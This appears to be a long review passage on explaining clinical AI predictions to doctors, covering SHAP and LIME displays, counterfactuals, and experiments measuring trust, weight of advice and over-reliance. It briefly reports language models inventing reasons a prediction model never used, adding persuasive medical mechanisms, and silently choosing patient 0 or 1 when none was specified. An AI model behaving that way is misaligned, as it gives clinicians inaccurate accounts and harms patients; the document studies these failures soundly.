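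For the public, the format mattered more. They rated their understanding at 6.6 out of 10 for the text, 5.6 for the SHAP chart and 5.5 for the simpler chart. The medical students rated theirs at 6.7 for the text, 6.8 for the simpler chart and 6.2 for the SHAP chart, but only the text's advantage over the SHAP chart was statistically reliable. The students trusted the simpler chart more than the SHAP chart and showed no clear preference for the text. The researchers did not test SHAP as text because they could find no wording that was both readable and faithful, so the experiment can't show whether text would have helped with SHAP too.

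Participants also had to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options. Both groups scored at about chance level, except that the students did somewhat better on the simpler method. Yet 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature for at least three of four patients, since they could see which bar was longest without knowing what its length measured.

Practising clinicians have done much better with SHAP. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the screen of a sepsis test with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the screen that included them. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also found that SHAP was the favourite among ten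 clinicians. Together with the rankings in the German interviews, these results are substantial evidence that clinicians can use the experts' chart, but weaker evidence that it improves decisions.

Designers have more options when a model reads clinical notes. One survey asked 32 practitioners, most of them nurses, how useful they found several formats, including words picked out by LIME, highlighted passages, similar past patients and written rationales. LIME scores single words, so it can highlight "pain" in "no chest pain" without the "no". A highlighted passage keeps the phrase together but may include words that had no effect on the prediction. Similar patients and written rationales are easy to understand, but a similar patient doesn't show which facts mattered, and a rationale is hard to check against the model.

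### Adding a clinical interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (Hur et al., 2025) makes the most direct comparison between the experts' chart and a display meant for clinicians. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made a decision about a fictitious patient, saw the advice of a decision support system and decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with the chart and a clinical interpretation. There were six cases for each display, and the order of the displays varied between participants.

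| Average score | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Acceptance, measured by how far the clinicians moved from their first decision towards the system's advice (the weight of advice), rose with each addition, as did the other scores. The additions did not make the system seem more complicated. Participants rated it about 2 on a five-point scale for unnecessary complexity with all three displays.

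The results varied with doctors' seniority and department. Senior hospital doctors rated the usability of the SHAP display at 78.4 without the interpretation and 78.9 with it, so the interpretation added almost nothing for them. Among residents, who are still in training, the rating rose from 64.4 to 70.4. In emergency departments, acceptance rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the full display. In surgical departments, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance.

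The experiment shows that clinicians respond to a display written for them. It included no AI experts, who might also have liked the interpretation, so it doesn't show that clinicians need a separate display. No group saw the interpretation without the chart, so the chart may have been unnecessary once the interpretation was there.

Higher acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is good, because acceptance also rises when doctors follow bad advice more closely. In Orlowska's thesis on explanations for hospital doctors in Pavia, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, although only half of all the predictions were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The results from Hur and colleagues therefore suggest that the clinical interpretation makes advice more persuasive and easier to use, but they don't show whether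 it makes decisions better.

### Change over time

A single blood value may matter less than whether it is rising or falling. Several participants in the German study wanted to see trends. One cardiologist said that "an 83% probability alone tells me little", but would call a patient immediately if the risk had increased tenfold.

A display can show how the patient's measurements have changed, how their attributions have changed, or both. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* (Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues, 2026) compares three such displays. The researchers' model used six hours of data to predict whether an intensive care patient would need a breathing tube within the next hour. They adapted SHAP to produce a bar chart, a heat map and a force plot, which shows how features push the prediction up or down. The heat map showed both the measurements and their attributions.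 In an online survey, 206 clinicians answered questions about the displays and chose a favourite.

| Display | Clinicians who preferred it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians misread the heat map more often than any other display, even though it was the most popular and they rated it highest for usefulness and ease of use. They had little time to learn it, so regular users might make fewer mistakes, but the survey did not test this. The Zurich doctor who had no use for a heat map of blood tests was thinking aloud about a patient, whereas these clinicians were answering a survey. A safer choice for a first version is a simple chart of the current reasons with a line graph of each measurement below it, since clinicians already read line graphs.

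### The prediction's reliability and the wider group

An explanation of one prediction doesn't show how often such predictions are right. Yet when Haas and colleagues asked what the SHAP chart conveyed about the prediction's reliability or accuracy, nine of the 15 participants responded favourably, although a SHAP chart would look just as convincing beside a wrong prediction. The display therefore needs a separate line on how often the model's predictions are right.

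The most useful figure is how often the predicted outcome occurred in past patients with a similar prediction, such as "Of 100 patients with a predicted risk above 90%, 93 had a heart attack." Doctors can understand it without knowing what an AUC is. If the model does worse for some group, such as people over 80, the figure for those patients should come from that group. But a narrow group soon has too few patients for a precise estimate. An observed rate of 93 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 86% to 97%, while 9 in 10 is compatible with roughly 60% to 98%. The AI team should choose the groups during technical validation, so that nobody can later pick a group because its figure looks best for a given patient.

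A measure of the model's confidence needs the same care, because people respond to it. Cau and Spano compared local with global explanations in two experiments on loan and hiring decisions, and found that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy and over-reliance. The UK workshops showed that a model can be 97% confident and wrong, so a confidence figure is useful only if the team has checked it against outcomes. A range can also be too wide to help. The Anchor in the German study covered risks from 67% to 100%, and one cardiologist could not tell from this which patient to see first.

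Comparing a patient's predicted risk with the cohort average helps readers interpret it, since a risk of 15% is high if the average is 3% but low if it is 40%. A ranking of features for the whole cohort, however, does not belong beside one patient's prediction. Barbu and colleagues gave participants a dashboard with global and local charts in adjacent panels and asked which feature had contributed most to the prediction for one patient. All five participants named the top feature for the whole cohort, including two who noticed that the question was ambiguous on that screen.

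A cohort ranking is the same for every patient, so it can't explain why two patients have different risks. Researchers compared global and local importance in a study with physicians and nurses, using real patients' records. They concluded that global importance was enough for patients with little data and that local importance made more sense for patients with a lot. However, they measured users' trust and reliance, and people can trust an explanation even when it doesn't describe the patient in question.

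The cohort ranking fits better in a short briefing before first use, along with where the training data came from, which groups the model performs poorly for, and what relevant information it isn't given. A cardiologist in the German study suggested including a few worked counterfactuals in the briefing.

### A short display with detail on request

Eight of the 15 German participants wanted several types of explanation together. One proposed showing a SHAP chart by default, with counterfactuals available on a click. Jung, working on a display for mechanical ventilation in intensive care, also found that clinicians wanted a concise explanation first and details on demand. Nurses preferred short points they could act on, while physicians wanted more detail.

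A layered display can serve different readers, which weakens the case for a separate design for each profession. An AI expert could find the LIME coefficients two levels deeper in the same explanation. But anything essential to safety, including the performance figure and any notice that the explanation failed its checks, has to be on the first screen, because a busy doctor may never open the second.

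### The invented patient at the bedside

The display below shows one way to present the LIME output. The patient, the ten-year period and the figure for past patients are invented.

| LIME output | Bedside display |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction: 0.95 | Predicted risk of a heart attack within ten years: 95% |
| Starting value: −0.078 | Predicted risk for a patient with none of the factors below: 5% |
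| Past angina: 0.50 | Past angina: adds 50 points |
| Age over 75: 0.26; atrial fibrillation: 0.26 | Age over 75 together with atrial fibrillation: adds 40 points |
| Linear prediction: 0.942; R²: 0.98 | – |
| – | Of 100 past patients with a predicted risk above 90%, 93 had a heart attack |
| – | Not used by the model: current medicines, today's symptoms |
| – | These figures do not show the effect of treatment |

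The prediction becomes a whole-number percentage with a time frame, since "a risk of 0.95" could refer to tonight or to the next decade. A risk can't be negative, so 5% replaces the starting value of −8%. The 5% comes directly from the model and gives the doctor something to compare with the 95%.

The largest change is to treat age and atrial fibrillation as one feature. LIME had split the extra risk from their combination between two coefficients. If the expert runs LIME again, switching them on and off together, only four cases remain, with risks of 95%, 55%, 45% and 5%. A linear model fits these exactly, and a doctor can add 5, 50 and 40 to get 95. The UK clinicians had struggled to see how a combination of features made a patient high-risk, and this explanation lists the combination on its own line.

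Real models are rarely this simple. When many features interact, no grouping gives exact figures, and it may be better for a designer to show bars in order of size, without numbers. This loses some precision, but the doctor could not have used it correctly anyway.

Only the AI team sees the linear prediction and R². Nothing in LIME's output corresponds to the last three lines. The note on medicines, for example, gives a doctor who knows about a relevant drug a reason to adjust the prediction.

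### Why a lower prediction is not a treatment effect

If this patient did not have atrial fibrillation, the model would give a risk of 65% instead of 95%. The model provides no grounds for concluding that treating the atrial fibrillation would lower the risk by 30 points, though a doctor could easily read the difference that way.

The model learned from people with and without atrial fibrillation, who also differ in other ways. Those with it may have more heart damage, which treating the rhythm would not repair. Many of them were probably already receiving treatment, so the 30 points may reflect the risk that remains despite treatment. The feature also records a diagnosis, which stays in the record after successful treatment, so the model still gives 95%. The 65% figure is for a different patient who never had the condition. To estimate the effect of treatment, researchers have to compare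 treated with untreated patients, preferably in a randomised trial.

Reading an explanation as causal can be badly wrong. The pneumonia model would predict a lower risk for a patient without asthma if someone added asthma to the record, but this doesn't mean that having asthma would help the patient. The mistake is harder to notice when the suggested change sounds healthy.

Some developers word explanations in ways that invite a causal reading. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives "reducing serum cholesterol by 40 mg/dL decreases predicted risk" as an example of what LIME can contribute. The word "predicted" makes the sentence defensible, but "reducing" suggests treating the patient with a drug. A better wording is "The model predicts a lower risk for patients whose cholesterol is 40 mg/dL lower." LIME's default output for tables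 wouldn't support even that, because it groups values into bins, and a drop of 40 mg/dL may fall within one bin. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns readers not to interpret SHAP values causally, but a doctor on a ward won't see such a warning unless it is also on the screen.

Counterfactuals carry the greatest risk because they consist entirely of such changes. The German cardiologists saw three examples for one patient. Some found them useful for thinking about therapy, but others objected that doctors could not directly influence NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. One cardiologist warned that a suggested rise in haemoglobin "might prompt someone to give a transfusion", which would be the wrong step, and said that a sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life. Six of the 15 participants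 at first mistook the examples for results from successive days.

A designer can remove some bad suggestions by holding constant the features that nobody can change, such as age and past illnesses, and keeping the others within observed ranges, as Barbu and colleagues did. This would have removed the UK counterfactual that required a patient to become younger. It would not have stopped the transfusion, because a higher haemoglobin is possible, common and within the normal range. The doctor also needs to know whether making a change would help the patient, which these filters don't test.

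None of the invented patient's three features can be changed. Removing past angina is the smallest change that would take the risk below 50%, but nobody can do that, and the other two features are age and a past diagnosis. The display should therefore offer no counterfactual. It should also avoid the phrase "no change would lower this risk", because a doctor could take it to mean that treatment is pointless, when the model's features don't include treatments.

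### Written and conversational explanations

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a paragraph that reads like a colleague's note, but the paragraph may include reasons the prediction model did not use. For the invented patient, it might mention high blood pressure, which often accompanies the other factors but is not one of the prediction model's features. Software can catch this error by comparing every feature in the text with the list of attributions.

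A medical mechanism added to the explanation is harder to catch. The text might say that atrial fibrillation can cause clots, which may block an artery of the heart. This is true, but the model contains nothing about clots, so the sentence makes the prediction look better founded than it is. A fluent writer could also make a faulty model look sound by writing, "Asthma lowers this patient's risk because inhaled steroids reduce inflammation in the lungs." A doctor who read that might accept a pattern that came from the intensive care given to asthma patients. The text should put the reasons for the model's prediction and any medical background under separate headings.

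Written explanations may still help. DHInsights, a health-technology publication, reports that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they received explanations from a language model, though they were not necessarily more accurate. This suggests that such text is useful to people who know enough to criticise it.

Barbu and colleagues built a conversational assistant in which the language model cannot change the results. A user types a question, and the language model chooses a function, such as "SHAP values for patient 42". The hospital's own software runs the function and puts the result into a fixed template. The language model never receives the result, so it cannot reword or embellish it, and patient records do not leave the hospital.

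Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both this assistant and the dashboard. The researchers had recruited ten but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI use or other misconduct. Four of the five correctly identified the main reason for one patient's prediction with the assistant, but none did with the dashboard. They typically rated the assistant two points higher out of five for ease of use and clarity, but trusted the two about equally. The three who gave interviews wanted the two combined. With so few participants, several of them students, these results are only a reason to build the combination and test it.

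The chat assistant caused a new confusion about which model made the predictions. When asked, one participant named the language model that ran the chat. Anyone who makes this mistake will judge the predictions by the quality of the conversation.

The assistant could also fetch a correct explanation for the wrong patient. The researchers gave six language models 343 test requests. The best model chose the right function with the right details in 90% of cases, and the one in the user study did so in 87%. When a request did not include a patient's number, two models sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user. A hospital can prevent this by taking the patient's identity from the open record and showing it above every answer. Some models also responded to questions about treatment by retrieving the patient's attributions and counterfactuals, which a doctor is most likely to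 mistake for advice after asking such a question. The best model consistently declined these questions and offered the functions it had.

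## How to measure whether explanations change clinicians' decisions

Clinicians can understand an explanation, like it and still treat the patient as they would have without it. To find out whether an explanation changes treatment, researchers must record clinicians' decisions as well as their opinions. They must also separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice it accompanies.

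### Four outcomes

Stated trust is the easiest outcome to measure. Participants rate statements such as "I trust the algorithm" from 1 to 5, usually after the last case. But a doctor who says they distrust a model may still adjust a dose because of a number it shows.

A second outcome is agreement with the explanation, for instance the share of its reasons that clinicians would have named themselves. This measures clinical plausibility, but doctors can agree with every reason and leave their decision unchanged because the reasons were already familiar.

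Change of decision is closer to what matters for patients. Participants decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and researchers count how often the two decisions differ. This works for choices such as admitting or discharging a patient. For a dose or a probability, a simple count would treat a tiny adjustment like a complete reversal, so researchers often use the weight of advice instead:

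$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a doctor first chooses a dose of 4, the system advises 8, and the doctor settles on 6. The weight of advice is then (6 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor kept the original dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted the advised dose.

Researchers differ in how they score responses that go against the advice. Suppose the doctor reacts against the advice and lowers the dose from 4 to 3. The formula gives −0.25. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, interpret negative values as a move away from the model. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, limit the measure to values between 0 and 1, so they would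 record 0. The version in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) ignores minus signs and would give 0.25, as if the doctor had moved towards the advice. Averages from these studies are therefore not strictly comparable. The formula is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so the measure leaves out patients about whom the clinician and the model already agree.

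An average weight of advice can describe almost no one's actual response. Laxar's physicians tended either to dismiss the advice or to move about halfway toward it. They did not move at all in 30% of cases, and the median weight of advice in the rest was 0.5. The overall median was 0.33, which corresponds to moving a third of the way.

The weight of advice does not distinguish good advice from bad, so Nicolson and colleagues also compare the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. Moving towards the model counts as appropriate reliance if the model was closer to the truth, and as over-reliance if it was further away. Failing to move towards a better estimate counts as under-reliance. This classification requires a known correct answer. Researchers can establish one for the age of a fetus, but experts disagree about the best drug dose for a patient with sepsis.

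### The comparison that isolates the explanation

Comparing clinicians who work alone with clinicians who have both AI advice and an explanation, as the UK pilot did, doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Without the prediction-only condition, we might have attributed the whole improvement of six percentage points to the heat map. The heat map added 0.8 points at most, and that difference was not statistically significant.

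To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers should compare the decisions clinicians make when given advice alone with those they make when given the same advice and an explanation. Researchers should also randomise which cases come with an explanation. If the explained cases always come last, participants will have had more practice by then, and may also be more tired or bored.

Recording each person's judgement before the advice appears gives a baseline, but people may change their minds simply because they look at a case twice. In Laxar's study, physicians reread the patient's chart before giving their second rating, so rereading may account for some of their movement towards the advice. Rereading should not distort the comparison between explained and unexplained advice, because it happened in both conditions.

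### Advice moved decisions, but explanations often added little

The largest of these experiments concerns treatment for sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The study's treatment advice came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of 17,083 patients in Boston.

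After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients on a computer under four conditions, with different patients in each. In the first condition, the doctors saw only the medical data. In the other three, they also saw either the doses that doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation.

The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour from the dose that doctors chose using the medical data alone. With an explanation, the shift was 85 ml per hour. For the vasopressor, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Information about other doctors' doses produced slightly smaller shifts that could have been due to chance. These figures count changes in either direction, so they measure how much the doses changed, not how closely the doctors followed the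 advice.

The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation was weak because it listed five features in which the patient was typical of the group but gave no reason why those doses suited that group. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. A better explanation might have influenced them more, although Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the advice alone may already have influenced the doctors as much as it could.

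The advice also made doses vary more between doctors when the recommended dose was above what doctors chose unaided, and less when it was below. This happened with and without an explanation. A hospital that installs such a system to make treatment more uniform could therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

In Vienna, Laxar and colleagues gave 32 physicians four hours to assess 59 critically ill patients from paper records. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of surviving with intensive care, saw a computed probability and then revised their estimate. They believed they were using two AI systems, only one of which gave explanations. In fact, both showed the same probabilities, and the explanation was a chart that mixed real and fictional factors, with randomly generated values. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without this chart and 0.31 with it, a difference that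 was not statistically significant.

This result is evidence against the idea that adding any explanation makes advice more persuasive, but it doesn't show what a faithful explanation would have done. But in an experiment outside medicine by Shafti and colleagues (2022), which Nagendran and colleagues discuss, explanations increased the AI's influence, and poor explanations increased it as much as good ones. The Vienna physicians questioned some of the factors on their chart, so their knowledge of the subject may have made them harder to persuade.

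Nicolson and colleagues used a task with a known answer. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head, without the measurements they normally rely on. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that matched parts of the image to similar parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement could easily be due to chance, as could the rise in the average weight of advice from 0.65 to 0.71.

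These clinicians followed the model much more than the Vienna physicians did, probably because nobody trains sonographers to judge age by eye. They would have done even better by copying the model's estimates, which were off by 9.4 days on average.

### An explanation that did change estimates

Panigutti and colleagues found a clear effect. They recruited health workers online and analysed the answers of 28 of them: 20 nurses, five doctors and three people in other roles. Each participant estimated how likely two patients were to have a heart attack soon. For one patient, the display showed only the AI's prediction of a heart attack. For the other, it also marked the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and the missing ones that would have changed it, and summarised them in writing. The order of the two displays varied between participants.

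The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. The AI's prediction counted as 100%, so a weight of 0.31 would move a first estimate of 60% to about 72%.

Several differences could explain why this result differs from the one in Vienna. The explanation in the heart-attack experiment was real, and it pointed to diagnoses that a participant might have overlooked. The Vienna physicians also received a probability, which they could average with their own, while a bare prediction of a heart attack is harder to weigh without reasons. But each participant in the heart-attack experiment saw only one patient with each display, so the finding rests on few judgements. Every prediction was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the explanation would have made bad advice more persuasive too.

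In a study by Hur and colleagues, surgeons and physicians accepted advice about blood orders more readily when it came with a SHAP chart. This is further evidence that explanations can make advice more persuasive, but researchers can't assume that they will.

Panigutti and colleagues suggest that their explanation suited health workers poorly because, like most such explanations, it was designed for debugging. One doctor complained that it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process". This fits the claim that clinicians need their own displays. But the explanation still changed participants' estimates, so a hospital can't assume that clinicians will ignore a poorly suited display.

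### Ratings can mislead in either direction

The Vienna experiment shows how ratings can make an explanation look more effective than it was. At least eight months after taking part, the physicians who remembered how much they had trusted each system gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system that explained its predictions and 4 to the one that didn't. Both systems had given the same probabilities, and the explanation had not increased the probabilities' influence on the physicians.

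In the heart-attack experiment, the explanation increased influence but did not change stated trust. A researcher who had collected only trust ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about influence in both cases.

Asking clinicians whether explanations are useful is not a dependable substitute for measuring whether their decisions change. Nagendran and colleagues asked doctors to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, and doctors in training gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. Doctors who rated the explanations higher did not follow the explained advice more closely.

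Self-reports are still worth collecting. The Vienna physicians' assessments of how much the software had influenced them had a correlation of 0.81 with their weight of advice. The correlation for trust was weaker (0.56), so asking about influence may be better than asking about trust. In the ultrasound experiment, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved with them. The experiment had only ten participants, so this is weak evidence that clinicians can tell when an explanation helps.

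### Opposite reactions and signs of confirmation bias

An average effect near zero can mean that an explanation affects nobody, or that it helps some people and hinders others. In the ultrasound experiment, one clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days when explanations were added, while another's rose by 4.6 days. Neither years of experience nor attitudes to AI predicted who would benefit, so it is hard to choose a display for each clinician in advance.

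Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, found a similar split in opinions. They asked 23 health professionals whether to admit ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. For the first five patients, participants saw a recommendation and a severity score. For the next five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. On average, trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. Yet 26% of participants found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions once it included explanations, and another 26% found it less helpful.

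The time participants took is more revealing. When they agreed with the model, the median time per patient fell from 48 seconds without an explanation to 38 seconds with one. When they disagreed, it rose from 61 seconds to 84, although this increase was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A clinician who finds familiar reasons on the screen may stop looking for others. The longer times could be a benefit if the explanation made people think harder before overriding the model.

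Decision times are only indirect evidence, however. The explained cases always came second, so participants may have worked faster because they knew the layout or wanted to finish. Nine of the 23 spent less than six minutes in total on the ten patients. Participants did not record a decision before seeing the model's recommendation, so the researchers could not tell who already agreed with it and who was persuaded by it.

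### Effects that the experiments could have missed

A result that is not statistically significant may mean only that the sample was too small. The last column of this table gives the difference that each experiment would have had about an 80% chance of detecting.

| Experiment | Outcome | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Average shift in fluid dose | 90 ml/h | 85 ml/h | about 60 ml/h |
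| Laxar and colleagues | Median weight of advice | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average weight of advice | 0.65 | 0.71 | about 0.3 |

Laxar and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 0.2. The other two figures are rough calculations from the published standard deviations. The fluid-dose figure assumes that those deviations describe variation between the 24 patients in the experiment. If they instead describe variation between individual prescriptions, the experiment could have detected a much smaller difference.

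Adding a SHAP chart raised the weight of advice by 0.11 in the experiment by Hur and colleagues. The two experiments in the table that used this measure were not designed to detect so small an effect reliably, so their results are evidence against a large effect of explanations but do not rule out a modest one. The Vienna result is the stronger of the two because it comes from 1,888 assessments and the small difference was in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

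The study by Wysocki and colleagues had a sample of 23, which was enough to detect a change in ratings of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. It could easily have missed a smaller gain in trust or understanding.

The analysis matters as well as the sample size. Nagendran and colleagues compared each condition with the medical data alone and did not report a direct test of advice with explanations against advice without them. Nicolson and colleagues compared the weight of advice with and without explanations as if different people had taken part in each condition, although the same ten clinicians took part in both. Comparing each clinician's own results across the two conditions would probably have been more sensitive.

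Researchers do better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter to patients, then report the explanation's effect with a confidence interval. The gap of 5 ml per hour in the sepsis experiment adds up to only 120 ml a day. A hospital could reasonably ignore a difference that small if the interval ruled out a much larger one.

### Why the early LIME study was more favourable

An early test of LIME with physicians seems much more encouraging. Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*, used LIME to explain a random forest that predicted sepsis. The physicians judged the predictions and ranked the most important features before they saw LIME's list.

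The clinicians agreed with the model in 87% of cases, according to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025). In 69% of cases, LIME's list of features shared at least two with theirs. 78% of the clinicians were satisfied with the explanations and 68% had a positive attitude towards them, though inconsistencies in LIME's output limited their trust.

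None of these figures measures whether the explanations changed a decision. The 87% measures the physicians' agreement with the model before they saw any explanation. The 69% measures plausibility, and the rest are opinions. No group received the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show what LIME added. The physicians could have been just as satisfied even if the explanations had no effect on treatment.

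The opinions also differ from those in the later sepsis experiment, where doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness. This may be because LIME often listed features that the physicians had chosen themselves, while some doctors found the AI Clinician's features implausible. The tasks also differed, and recognising sepsis may call for different reasons than choosing a dose to treat it.

Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and classed clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20, neutral in 11 and negative in none. The main method was a survey in 16 evaluations, thinking aloud in five and interviews in four. The median number of participants was about 16, and only nine evaluations had 30 or more.

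The review classifies every evaluation by how clinicians perceived the explanations, but does not count how many evaluations measured decisions. The listed methods aren't enough to work out that number, because some of the "surveys", including the experiment by Hur and colleagues, recorded decisions as well as opinions. A positive classification doesn't mean that decisions improved. The review gives one to a 116-clinician study of skin cancer by Chanda and colleagues (2024), in which explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. In another study in the review, by Matthiesen and colleagues (2021), LIME made clinicians more confident about predictions of a dangerous heart rhythm but did not change their decisions.

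*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reports that earlier clinician studies of a single type of explanation each left out at least one of four outcomes: trust in the model, understanding of the model, understanding of the explanation, and influence. Even a randomised experiment can measure opinions instead of decisions. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, researchers randomly assigned participants to a fictitious sepsis system with or without explanations, but the outcome was how much participants said they trusted it.

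### From test cases to live care

The experiments described here on influence over clinicians' decisions all used written cases, old records or stored images rather than live care, even when a working system existed. In December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in China began using a model that recommends insulin doses and explains them. But *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compared no advice, advice alone and explained advice by having eight clinicians assess the records of 40 patients.

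On a ward, doctors can examine the patient and see how a first dose works before choosing the next. They may also skip an explanation they would read in an experiment. A live trial could give every clinician the same advice, show the explanation for a random half of the patients, and compare the doses clinicians order for the two groups. Software could log most of this without extra work for staff, but calculating the weight of advice would require someone to record a provisional dose before the advice appeared.

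If a trial randomises by patient, clinicians may learn from the cases with explanations and apply that knowledge to the cases without them, which would make the explanations look less effective than they are. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem, but wards differ in their patients and practices, so the trial would need many wards.

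## How to test whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors

If an explanation makes doctors follow a model more closely, their decisions get better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong. A single acceptance rate mixes these effects. To test whether an explanation leads to appropriate reliance, researchers have to include some advice they know is wrong and score responses to it separately.

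### Why right and wrong advice need separate scores

Suppose a model advises doctors to admit or discharge each patient, and only one of the two decisions is correct, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice decides correctly. Suppose an explanation raises doctors' acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and their acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 60%. The table gives the number of correct decisions per 100 patients. In each sum, the first number is right advice that doctors accepted and the second is wrong advice that they rejected.

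| | Model right for 90 patients | Model right for 60 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 72 + 6 = 78 | 48 + 24 = 72 |
| With explanation | 81 + 4 = 85 | 54 + 16 = 70 |

The same explanation improves decisions with the better model and worsens them with the poorer one. It raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when the model's advice is right and lowers it by 20 when the advice is wrong, so it helps overall only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

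A model can outperform clinicians on average but not for the patients about whom doctors most want help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis to test a model that recommends fluids and vasopressors. They estimated that its recommendations would lead to better outcomes overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but the estimated advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and for those whose possible treatments varied widely.

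Doctors' overall accuracy can also rise while they get worse at telling right advice from wrong. With the better model in the example, their accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, but the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice shrinks from 40 points to 30. A doctor who accepted all the advice would be correct for 90% of patients without catching any of the model's errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, does not count such compliance as appropriate, however accurate the system is.

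Some errors also do more harm than others. With the better model, the explanation prevents 90 errors and causes 20 new ones among 1,000 patients. A hospital could still reject the explanation if the new errors were more than 4.5 times as harmful as the prevented ones, for instance because clinicians sent home patients who were having a heart attack.

Another weakness of acceptance rates is that a doctor who accepts right advice may have agreed with it from the start. If researchers know what each doctor would have decided alone, they can restrict the analysis to cases where the doctor and the model disagreed. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of wrong initial decisions that doctors correct when the model gives the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of right initial decisions that doctors keep when the model gives the wrong answer.

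*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports how often 46 physicians adopted a language model's right answers to medical questions and how often they resisted its wrong ones. Both rates were about 64%, and the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. When a citation supported the model's answer, however, they adopted right answers much more often (77% instead of 34%) and resisted wrong ones much less often (35% instead of 92%). Answers with and without a supporting citation may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole change. A citation is also not a local explanation, because it supports the answer without describing what drove the model. Still, overall accuracy alone would not have shown how often physicians accepted wrong answers that had a supporting citation.

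Experts disagree about sepsis treatments, so Sivaraman and colleagues had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment for each test case before recruiting participants. The ratings served as the standard for judging treatments.

### A biased model and its heat maps

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

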